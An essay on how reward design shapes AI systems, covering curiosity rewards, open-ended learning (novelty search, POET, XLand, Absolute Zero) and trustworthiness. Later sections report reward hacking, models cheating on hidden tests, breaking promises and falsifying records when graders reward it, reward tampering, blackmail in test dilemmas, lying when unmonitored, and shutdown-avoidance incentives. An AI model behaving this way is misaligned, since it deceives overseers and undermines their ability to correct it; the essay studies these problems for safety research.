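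Steven Byrnes places drives like these in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On his account, more than nine-tenths of the brain by volume learns from scratch during life, while largely innate circuits in those two regions supply the rewards. The drives include curiosity, hunger, pain and social drives such as wanting other people's approval. This resembles the arrangement of Singh and colleagues, with evolution as the search. However, neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex is organised at birth, and nobody has a full list of the drives or a formula for any of the social ones.

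Outside rewards can also weaken an existing interest, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. In 1971, Edward Deci gave 24 students a block puzzle in three sessions and paid half of them for their solutions in the second session only. During a break in the third session, the paid students played with the puzzle less than they had in the first, while the others played slightly more. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, those children chose to draw about half as much as children who had received the same certificate as a surprise. Psychologists still dispute how general the effect is.

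The paid students are a poor guide to whether rewarding an AI system for correct answers will destroy its curiosity. If a designer rewarded a curious agent for a task and then stopped, the agent's curiosity reward would still be there, and further training should bring back roughly the old behaviour, whereas the students fell below where they had started. Surprise also has the opposite effect in the maze, where an unexpected reward changes the table more than an expected one. A common explanation of the human effect is that people who expect payment come to believe they are working for the money, but the maze agent has no beliefs about its own motives. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in language models looks similar but has a simpler explanation, which is that training made the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

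## Can a system become general by inventing its own problems?

In the experiments on inner rewards, a designer still chose the problems. Open-ended learning has no final task, and new problems appear throughout training. Its supporters argue that no designer could write enough problems to make a system general. Some also argue that aiming at a difficult goal can stop a system from reaching it.

### Ignoring the exit

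Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it helps to measure progress towards it. The early steps towards a distant goal often look nothing like the goal. Vacuum tubes led to the electronic computer, for example, but the people who developed them were not trying to compute anything.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary program kept a population of small neural networks, let each one steer a robot, and made altered copies of the best. In the ordinary version, the best robots were those that finished closest to the exit in a straight line. In novelty search, they were those that finished far from where other robots had finished. If a robot stops at point *x*, its score is

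novelty(x) = average distance from *x* to the *k* nearest stopping points of other robots

where the other robots include the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The program stopped when a robot reached the exit, but the exit had no effect on the score.

| How the program chose robots to copy | Easier maze, runs solved out of 40 | Harder maze, runs solved out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
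| At random | 21 | 4 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The harder maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the way out first leads away from it. Robots chosen for closeness therefore collected in the dead ends. Under novelty search, robots soon stopped earning high scores for reaching a crowded dead end, so they spread out until one found the exit.

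Novelty search failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then score as novel by moving into empty space, and only 5 of 100 runs solved the maze, compared with 2 of 100 for the search for the exit. Novelty search also did much worse when the program compared robots only by their distance from the exit, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could then look the same. The method therefore needs a confined world and a good description of behaviour. The researchers had chosen to compare where robots stopped, which suits a task about reaching a place.

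The experiment is also stronger evidence against using a misleading measure of progress than against having a goal. Rewarding the robots for reducing their distance to the exit along the corridors would have led them straight out, but nobody could calculate that distance without knowing the route. Nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal such as a scientific theory that hasn't been thought of yet, so progress towards it can't be measured this way.

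### The simplest unsolved problem

Novelty search looks for new behaviour in one fixed maze. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a program that also invents the tasks. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the program's current problem solver, and accepts the first pair that passes three checks:

- The old solver cannot solve the new task.
- The changed solver can.
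- The changed solver can still solve every earlier task.

The search favours pairs that are quick to describe and to check, so it tends to find the simplest problem that the solver cannot yet solve. An early task might be to copy an input. Once the solver can copy any input, copying no longer counts as new. A task can also be to solve an old problem using less time or memory, which pushes the program to simplify what it has learned.

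The third check prevents forgetting, but repeating every old task after every change would be slow. A solver made of separate parts is faster to check, because changing one part requires retesting only the tasks that use it. The search should therefore favour modular solvers even if modularity isn't an explicit goal.

These checks guarantee a growing list of solved tasks, but the tasks may have little to do with one another. A solver could satisfy the checks by memorising one random string after another until its memory ran out. The preference for short descriptions discourages this, since a random string takes many bits to describe. Schmidhuber hopes that the solver will find outside problems easier as its repertoire grows, as children reuse skills they learned in play. The checks do not ensure this.

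### Obstacle courses that breed

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) put problem invention into practice with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent. Each course has its own agent, and the program repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents can already cross them, for instance by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if its first agent scores between 50 and 300 there, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial, and it prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
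2. It trains every agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent if a newcomer does better.

On three of the courses that POET invented and solved, the best of five agents trained from scratch scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as solving a course. These agents had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles because they lost 100 points if they fell. Training agents on a series of steadily harder courses leading to a chosen target, with the same amount of computation as POET, often worked for the less difficult targets but not for the hardest. POET solved none of the hardest courses when it could not transfer agents between courses.

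For example, an agent on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after further training, while the crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount. Someone designing training for flat ground would probably not have thought to add stumps.

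The comparison favours POET, since the test courses were ones it had already solved. If someone had picked a course in advance, POET might never have reached it. Its agents also earned an ordinary reward for walking forward, and its courses varied in only five features, such as the height of stumps and the roughness of the ground. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

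An agent can also set its own goals in a world that somebody else built. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call such agents "autotelic" in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An autotelic robot might choose goals by learning progress, practising whichever skill is improving fastest. The REAL competition uses the two-phase test that Baldassarre describes. A simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first plays with objects, then has to recreate arrangements of them chosen by the organisers. Sigaud and colleagues don't count every autotelic agent as open-ended, because an agent with a finite list of goals will eventually run out of them.

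### Billions of games

DeepMind tested generated problems on a much larger scale in XLand, a family of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a description of its goal and earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the conditions hold.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a program proposed games and filtered them. The agent trained on a game only if a player that moved at random did badly at it, and the agent reliably beat that player but rarely scored very highly. As the agent improved, harder games passed the filter. Without this filter, the agent's score on its weaker games was about 65 per cent lower.

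The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test games, none of which it had trained on. The rest were impossible for people too, for example because they required making an opponent pick something up. The agent could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had not trained on either. But earning some reward is a low standard, since the agent only has to meet its goal on one step out of 900. In games the researchers wrote by hand, it met its goal on an average of 585 steps, at least 65 per cent of the best possible result.

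The agent sometimes solved problems in ways that looked inventive. In one world it had to reach an upper floor without a ramp, which it never had to do in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues point out that the throwing may just be a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works.

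A later agent, AdA, had to discover rules as it played, because they were often hidden. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear and leave a purple cube. AdA attempted each game several times and remembered its earlier attempts, but its parameters stayed fixed.

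AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 games held out of training. On 30 games written by hand, its median score rose with practice about as fast as human players' scores did, although the players complained of delays in the controls. Training on a pool of 25 billion games gave better results than training on 200 million, especially for larger networks. Choosing training games at the edge of AdA's ability worked much better than choosing them at random.

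AdA is good evidence that rewards for reaching set goals can produce an ability to learn new tasks, provided the goals are varied enough. But AdA failed a game in which people easily used one object as a tool to move another, probably because that situation is extremely rare in XLand, where it trained. Rarity in training probably also explains KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. DeepMind's researchers had also written the language in which every goal and rule was expressed, so the program that generated the games could vary them enormously but could not invent a new kind of game.

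### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, estimate that for people watching AdA, the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They propose a definition of open-endedness that makes this measurable.

An observer watches a system produce a series of things, which might be aircraft designs, proofs or strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output has two properties, where E stands for the average over chance events:

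- It is novel. For any *t* and any later item *T*, a still later item *T′* is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- It is learnable. Having seen *t′* items instead of a smaller number *t* makes any later item *T* easier to predict: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A screen of random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise finds later frames no harder to predict than earlier ones. A screen that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because seeing past channels doesn't help an observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues think that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, meets both conditions for human players. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who improved by studying them, but it was open-ended only in Go.

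Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse couldn't learn anything from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in them. A language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that text, though it may seem so to a person who can't remember all of the text.

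Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended because it has to discover things people don't know. They doubt anyone could collect a fixed dataset that teaches discovery, since people seldom write down how ideas developed. They therefore expect a superhuman system to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. In 2024 they predicted that scaling up models trained on passive data would soon bring diminishing returns. That prediction has had no clean test, because developers have since added a great deal of reward training, in which models learn from their own attempts.

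The case for novelty is strong, but a system could be superhuman even if people couldn't learn from its results. A system that proved one important theorem after another in ways nobody could follow would be superhuman at mathematics without being open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues want learnability partly because people could neither use nor oversee a system they couldn't learn from. Learnability is more convincing as a requirement for the superhuman AI that people should want than for any superhuman AI that could exist.

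### Language models that set their own exercises

A language model can write far more varied problems than POET or XLand can generate. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes programming exercises and learns from solving them. Take a short program that sorts a list and deletes the first item, so that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 3]. The method makes three kinds of exercise from such programs:

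| Given | The model has to find |
|---|---|
| The program and the input [3, 1, 2] | The output |
| The program and the output [2, 3] | An input that produces it |
| Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | The program |

Before accepting an exercise, the system runs the program to confirm that it works, is safe and always gives the same output. It also checks the model's answers by running code. The model earns one reward for solving exercises and another for writing good ones. The reward for writing an exercise is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise increases with difficulty. For example, an exercise that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. Exercises that the model solves only some of the time are also the ones it can learn from by answering them several times.

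A coding model with seven billion parameters gained about 5 points in programming from this training. It also gained about 15 points in mathematics without practising any mathematics problems, so the training did transfer between subjects. *Absolute Zero* is named for its use of no outside exercises, but it starts with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. The gain in mathematics may therefore come from making existing skills more reliable.

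In *Absolute Zero*, the model chose the exercises, but a computer still decided which answers were right. The method therefore extends the verifiable reward to an unlimited supply of problems without replacing it. A 2025 system called R-Zero had no such check. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems, another solved them, and the system treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The solver improved, but as the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. A system that trains on its own mistakes will eventually stop improving or get worse.

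Other systems rewrite their own code. In 2003 Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would change its program only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available, so the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 relied on tests. It was a coding agent that edited the software around a fixed language model, such as its tools for viewing and changing files. It kept an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and could build on any of them. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It improved less when it could build only on its latest version, which supports Lehman and Stanley's point that the route to a good solution may lead through poor ones. But a programming test still determined which changes counted as improvements.

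Research agents in 2026 also did best when each experiment returned a score, and had trouble judging proposals that nobody had tried.

It is hard to measure whether such gains could continue indefinitely. A fixed test has a maximum score, so scores on it must eventually stop rising even if the system keeps learning, and a system that writes its own tests may be making them easier. Sigaud and colleagues quote a 1969 version of this problem from a writer named Reader, who argued that if people can master an endless range of tasks, no comparison of performance could prove that a machine was their equal.

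### Two identical skulls

Some supporters of open-ended search think it also changes how a system organises what it knows. Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that calculated the colour of each point from its position. The site showed 15 pictures, the user picked one or more favourites, and an evolutionary program altered the networks behind those favourites to make the next 15. Users who followed whatever looked interesting found pictures of butterflies, cars and a skull.

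Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained a second network to reproduce the first network's picture of the skull. They gave it the same layout but random starting connections, and used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical. Each picture shows its network's output for every possible input, so no test of outputs could tell the two networks apart.

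They are very different inside. Each neuron responds to every point, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture too. In the evolved network these pictures are mostly simple and symmetrical, and changing a single connection may open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network they are irregular patches, and changing a connection distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement a fractured entangled representation, because the network stores one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several places (fractured), and features that ought to be independent change together (entangled).

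The evolved network comes closer to understanding as Queloz and Beckmann define it, since it contains a shorter model of how the parts of the picture depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains this. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, so later networks could build on it. The trained network had to match the finished picture from the start.

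They suspect that language models have the same fault, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to add separately for each kind of thing. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single method of addition or been trained on more examples of each kind, and its answers alone don't show which.

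The skulls are a toy example, and the two networks differed in more than whether they had a target. Picbreeder's program also began with tiny networks and added neurons gradually, which favours simple structure. When Woolley and Stanley (2011) used Picbreeder images as targets for the same type of evolutionary program, it produced much larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the target matters too. But people had found the skull by exploring what small networks happened to draw, so a neat network for it was certain to exist. There might not be one for a picture chosen in advance. Kumar and colleagues also accept that training on many skulls rather than one might lead a network to discover symmetry.

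In November 2026 Lehman and Stanley helped to show that ordinary training can produce more orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network, the unified factored organizer, that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network learns to reduce both its own error on the task and the organizer's reconstruction error. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so reducing the second error favours them. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons.

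They also tested the method on division in a number system that wraps round at 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. A transformer can memorise its training examples long before it can solve new ones. In one run with a standard technique that keeps the connections small, it fitted the examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. When the organizer was added to the standard technique, the typical network generalised in about a twelfth as many steps. So a training signal for orderly internal activity can speed up the discovery of a general rule, at least in a small and very regular domain. No one has yet run a comparable test of the organizer in a large language model. If it works there, designers could get some of the benefits that Kumar and colleagues found in Picbreeder without running an open-ended search.

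### Who decides what is interesting

Most pictures that Picbreeder's networks can draw are shapeless blobs, and the search succeeded because people kept choosing the exceptions. Kumar and colleagues note that people find symmetry and other regular patterns attractive. Human taste may therefore explain much of the networks' tidiness, along with the absence of a target.

Programs that run without people still rely on somebody's judgement about what is interesting. Lehman and Stanley decided that the interesting thing about a robot was where it stopped, and POET's designers decided that gaps and stumps were worth varying. Hughes and colleagues make this judgement explicit in their definition by letting the observer choose how to measure prediction errors, so whatever the observer tries to predict counts as interesting. The definition is precise, but someone still has to choose the observer.

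Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models could judge what is interesting, because they have learned from human text what people find interesting. Voyager, an agent built in 2023 for the game *Minecraft*, worked partly in this way. A language model proposed the next task, wrote a program to carry it out, and saved the working programs for later use. Sheppard and colleagues point to a more direct test, a 2026 project in which Earle and others rebuilt Picbreeder and had AI agents choose the pictures, to see whether the agents could match the creativity of the original users.

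Language models are less reliable judges of research, as the tests on safety proposals showed. A judge that has learned past human taste may also reject discoveries that would change that taste. PowerPlay needs no such judge, but it has no way to favor important problems over trivial ones of equal difficulty. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system could end up working only on obscure theorems. In their view, no one has yet found a way to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

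## Which of these rewards would produce a system that can be trusted?

Two agents can earn the same reward for obeying a rule even if one obeys because it cares about what the rule protects and the other because somebody is checking. They will behave differently once nobody checks. To trust a system, people need some idea of what it will do when its reward is absent or differs from what they wanted, and that depends on the motives its training created.

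### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, in which the company trained an agent on the score of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, so the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

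DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards an agent for steps on the way to a goal, and notes that such a reward can change which policy is best. A standard remedy is to give each place on the course a value that rises towards the finish, and to reward the agent by the change in value after each move. Moving from a place with a value of 3 to one with a value of 5 gives a reward of 2, and moving back gives −2, so the total reward for a full circle is zero. But the designer has to know which places are closer to the finish, which is easy on a race course and hard in scientific research.

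*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that the problem is general. The paper calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Suppose a designer cares only about finished races, but the score gives 10 points for a finish and 1 for a target. An agent that gives up one finish for eleven extra targets gains a point but does worse at what the designer wanted. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also doesn't cover agents limited to a finite set of policies, for which useful unhackable pairs always exist.

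Automatic checks have the same weakness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

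### Whether reward becomes the goal

Reward hacking is a behaviour, and an agent can do it without any concept of reward. The boat may have learned only to turn left in the lagoon. A reward-seeking system is motivated by reward and acts on its beliefs about what will earn it. Many safety researchers used to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with this motive, because training selects for high reward.

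Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes and considers pressing it. Nothing in its training has strengthened a desire for button presses. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press it. Similarly, people who understand how an addictive drug works often avoid trying it.

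Turner also thinks the argument from selection proves too much, since it would imply that people aim to spread their genes because evolution selected them for doing so, and hardly anyone has that aim. Selecting agents that get reward also favors agents that seek whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward.

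One counterargument, a version of which Turner raises, is that training on varied tasks may strengthen an interest in what the grader rewards more than any other interest. That interest helps with every task, whether mazes, sonnets or software, while an interest in red objects helps with only a few. Language models also start reward training with knowledge the robot lacked, because they have already been trained on text about rewards and graders.

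In 2025 Turner accepted the point about language models and withdrew the original essay's argument that an agent could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system whose main aim is the reward signal itself. Most of what people call reward hacking is a model finding an unintended way to pass a test, rather than trying to take over the process that computes its reward. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude towards such tampering, the model altered its own reward in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

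### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The dispute is hard to settle by watching a model's behaviour, because seeking reward and doing what the developers want usually lead to the same actions. Reading its reasoning helps a little. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote more about graders and oversight as its capabilities training went on. On tests of its honesty and obedience, the share of answers in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though that stage of training included no such tests. In at least one test, the share rose without its reasoning getting longer. But a model can think about its grader and then ignore it, or follow its grader without mentioning it.

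Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, therefore changed what models believed and measured how their behaviour changed. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts about a trivial matter of style, such as whether programs should use single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy read the opposite. The measure is

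grader gap = rate of double marks in the first copy − rate of double marks in the second

If the first copy uses double marks in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points and the model follows the grader. A negative gap means the model follows the leadership, and a gap near zero means it follows neither.

The documents need to describe what both the grader and users want, because a model told only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them. Training on documents also works better than stating the preference in the request, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and users wanted different styles, and used the one users wanted because it recognised the request as a test.

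The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in its capabilities training and before any safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly favored the grader as training went on, whether it conflicted with the leadership, the users or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. When two of the other authorities conflicted in the documents, the models' preference between them changed much less.

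Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. In each case the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
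|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When it expected a reward for honesty, the later model was the more honest of the two, and an examiner who tested it then would have concluded that training had improved its character. Before it had read any of the documents, however, it broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time, which suggests that it already assumed that finishing was what counted.

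To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. From before that training to after it, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. They also trained three models to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

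This is good evidence that reward training can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the documents had failed to convince it. Turner's narrower claim still holds, because a model that wants to pass its grader's checks doesn't necessarily want to seize control of them. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 rejected the reassuring view that it cared only about reward on the current task, and said that nobody could tell what it cared about.

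In a test that tempts o3 to falsify records, safety training reduced the rate of falsification from 95.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent in the released version. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. In a test with an impossible coding task, that share fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. OpenAI could not say whether the model had acquired better reasons in the first test or had stopped writing the old ones down.

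### Learning not to get caught

Steven Byrnes expects a worse outcome from most current rewards. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what a system visibly does and what happens in the world. Game scores, test suites and human ratings are all behaviorist. A designer may intend to punish lying, but a behaviorist reward can only punish lies that somebody detects, so the system receives the same rewards whether the intended rule is "don't lie" or "don't get caught lying".

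Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a lie that goes unnoticed, −10 for a lie that is noticed, and 0 for honesty. A monitor sees 95 of every 100 tasks. If the agent can't tell which tasks the monitor sees, each lie earns it −9.45 on average, so it does best to be honest. If it can tell, it earns 5 by lying only on the five tasks the monitor doesn't see. The reward therefore favours an agent that lies when it is safe to do so over one that never lies. Byrnes predicts that a capable agent would extend this lesson to much larger deceptions, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory to gather money and power. He has criticised Silver and Sutton's plan for adjustable rewards on similar grounds.

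Developers could set traps, which are tests disguised as chances to break the rules. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they change what an agent wants. A prisoner who is repeatedly caught trying to escape learns which methods fail, but will still leave if the guards disappear and the gate is open.

Several objections have some force:

- **The exception may never arise.** Training can strengthen a secret lie only if the agent tells one and benefits. Byrnes answers that an agent can't learn rules without sometimes breaking them and that no monitor catches everything. That fits an agent that starts from nothing better than a language model, which has read a great deal about honesty before its first reward. Byrnes agrees that text prediction supplies good habits, but expects heavy reward training to wear them away.
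- **Oversight can grow with the system.** A trustworthy assistant could help people to monitor a slightly more capable successor, and so on. When a reader of the essay on LessWrong suggested this, Byrnes called it a valid counterargument to the original wording and rewrote the passage, while doubting the plan for other reasons.
- **Current chatbots do not plot coups.** Byrnes replies that their abilities came mainly from predicting text and that training on human ratings is too weak to create such plans. The essay does concede that models trained on verifiable rewards have often lied and cheated.

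Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find the policy with the highest reward. But the late version of o3 behaved roughly as the argument predicts, because its honesty depended on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

People sometimes behave well when nobody is watching, which Byrnes takes as evidence that better rewards are possible. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for a field devoted to finding them and suggests starting with human social instincts. On this account, people get a small reward, felt as pride, from merely imagining a friend's approval, so a thought can earn reward without any outward act. An artificial version would have to read some of the system's thoughts to compute its reward. Byrnes has no finished design, and the idea has a serious difficulty. OpenAI warns that if developers train a model against its written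 reasoning or against detectors inside it, the model may learn to avoid detection there too, so rewarding a system for its thoughts could teach it to hide some of them.

### Would a curious AI value people?

Curiosity rewards are not behaviorist, since they depend on what the agent has learned, but Byrnes thinks they make a system harder to align with human interests. Elon Musk took the opposite view when launching xAI. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind because it would find humanity much more interesting than the absence of humans (Fortune, 2023).

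Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that fruit flies fascinate plenty of scientists, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Being interesting may protect a species from extinction, but it doesn't stop anyone from experimenting on its members. He also thought the plan would fail earlier, because it would not produce the AI that Musk wanted.

The formulas for curiosity support the first reply. A reward for learning progress encourages an agent to improve its predictions, which it can do as much by watching people suffer as by watching them prosper. The reward also runs out once the agent has learned what it can. Musk compares a world with people to a world without them, while a curious AI would compare people with whatever else it could use the same resources to learn from. It might also find that encrypted streams yield more reward than either.

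Knowledge-seeking agents avoid one kind of self-deception. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving various agents a "delusion box", a device between an agent and the world that lets the agent choose what it observes. They considered ideal agents with unlimited computing power:

| What the agent seeks | What it would do with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Show itself the highest reward |
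| A goal that it recognises by observation | Show itself the goal |
| Accurate prediction | Show itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Ignore it, because it would learn nothing from a picture it had chosen |

The last row follows from information gain. An image that the agent itself programmed fits all its theories about the world equally well, so seeing it rules none of them out. The original agent assumed a world without chance, so an unpredictable coin would look to it like a source of knowledge. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to worlds with chance and showed that their agent does not mistake noise for information.

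An agent with no wish to fool itself has an important advantage over one that would fake its own reward, but it may still harm others, because it has reason to take equipment and energy for its experiments and to resist anyone who would interrupt them. Rewarding empowerment is worse in this respect. An agent that has been switched off can't affect what it observes, so its empowerment is 0 bits, which gives it a direct incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off. A designer could use either reward more safely in small amounts, or within limits that the agent can't change, but safety would then depend mostly on the limits.

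### Surprise as a safety problem

Open-ended systems pose a different problem because their makers want them to do things nobody expected. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that the creativity of such systems is in tension with control over them. Restricting the search tightly enough to predict its results may also rule out the discoveries it was meant to produce.

Hughes and colleagues' definition makes this tension precise, because it requires an observer's prediction errors to keep growing. If the observer is responsible for safety, those errors measure how far the system has moved beyond the behaviour the observer has tested. Their second condition, learnability, helps somewhat, because an observer who studies each new result can predict the next ones better. But the observer must keep up, and a safety test of this month's system is little evidence that next month's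 version, with newly invented goals, will be safe. Keeping the system in a simulation reduces the danger as long as people examine what it produces before they use it.

### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in 2025 building a system without motives. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training rewards neither pleasing people nor achieving results in the world. Silver and colleagues had objected that prediction gives an agent no basis for choosing an action, but Bengio's group wants a system that has no such basis.

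Besides helping with research, the Scientist AI could act as a guard for other AI agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit, such as one in a million. The guard would need to be accurate about very rare events, and agents that succeed at many goals can still be badly wrong about such events.

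The proposal removes the incentive to cheat a grader, but people could restore it by repeatedly asking the system which action is most likely to achieve something and then carrying out the answer. Anyone who does this has built an agent with a very good world model. Science also involves choosing experiments, and a system that chose them to learn as much as possible would be close to the knowledge-seeking agent. Bengio's group would have to limit how strongly the system optimizes this choice, or leave it to people. A subtler problem is that people with goals wrote most of the world's text, so a system that learns to predict it also learns to predict manipulation. Its designers must ensure that it reports what is probably true instead of what someone would probably say.

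### Giving the reasons

If a system is going to act, its developers can try to teach it why some actions are wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging a rival's research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22 per cent of the time. The researchers trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

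| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

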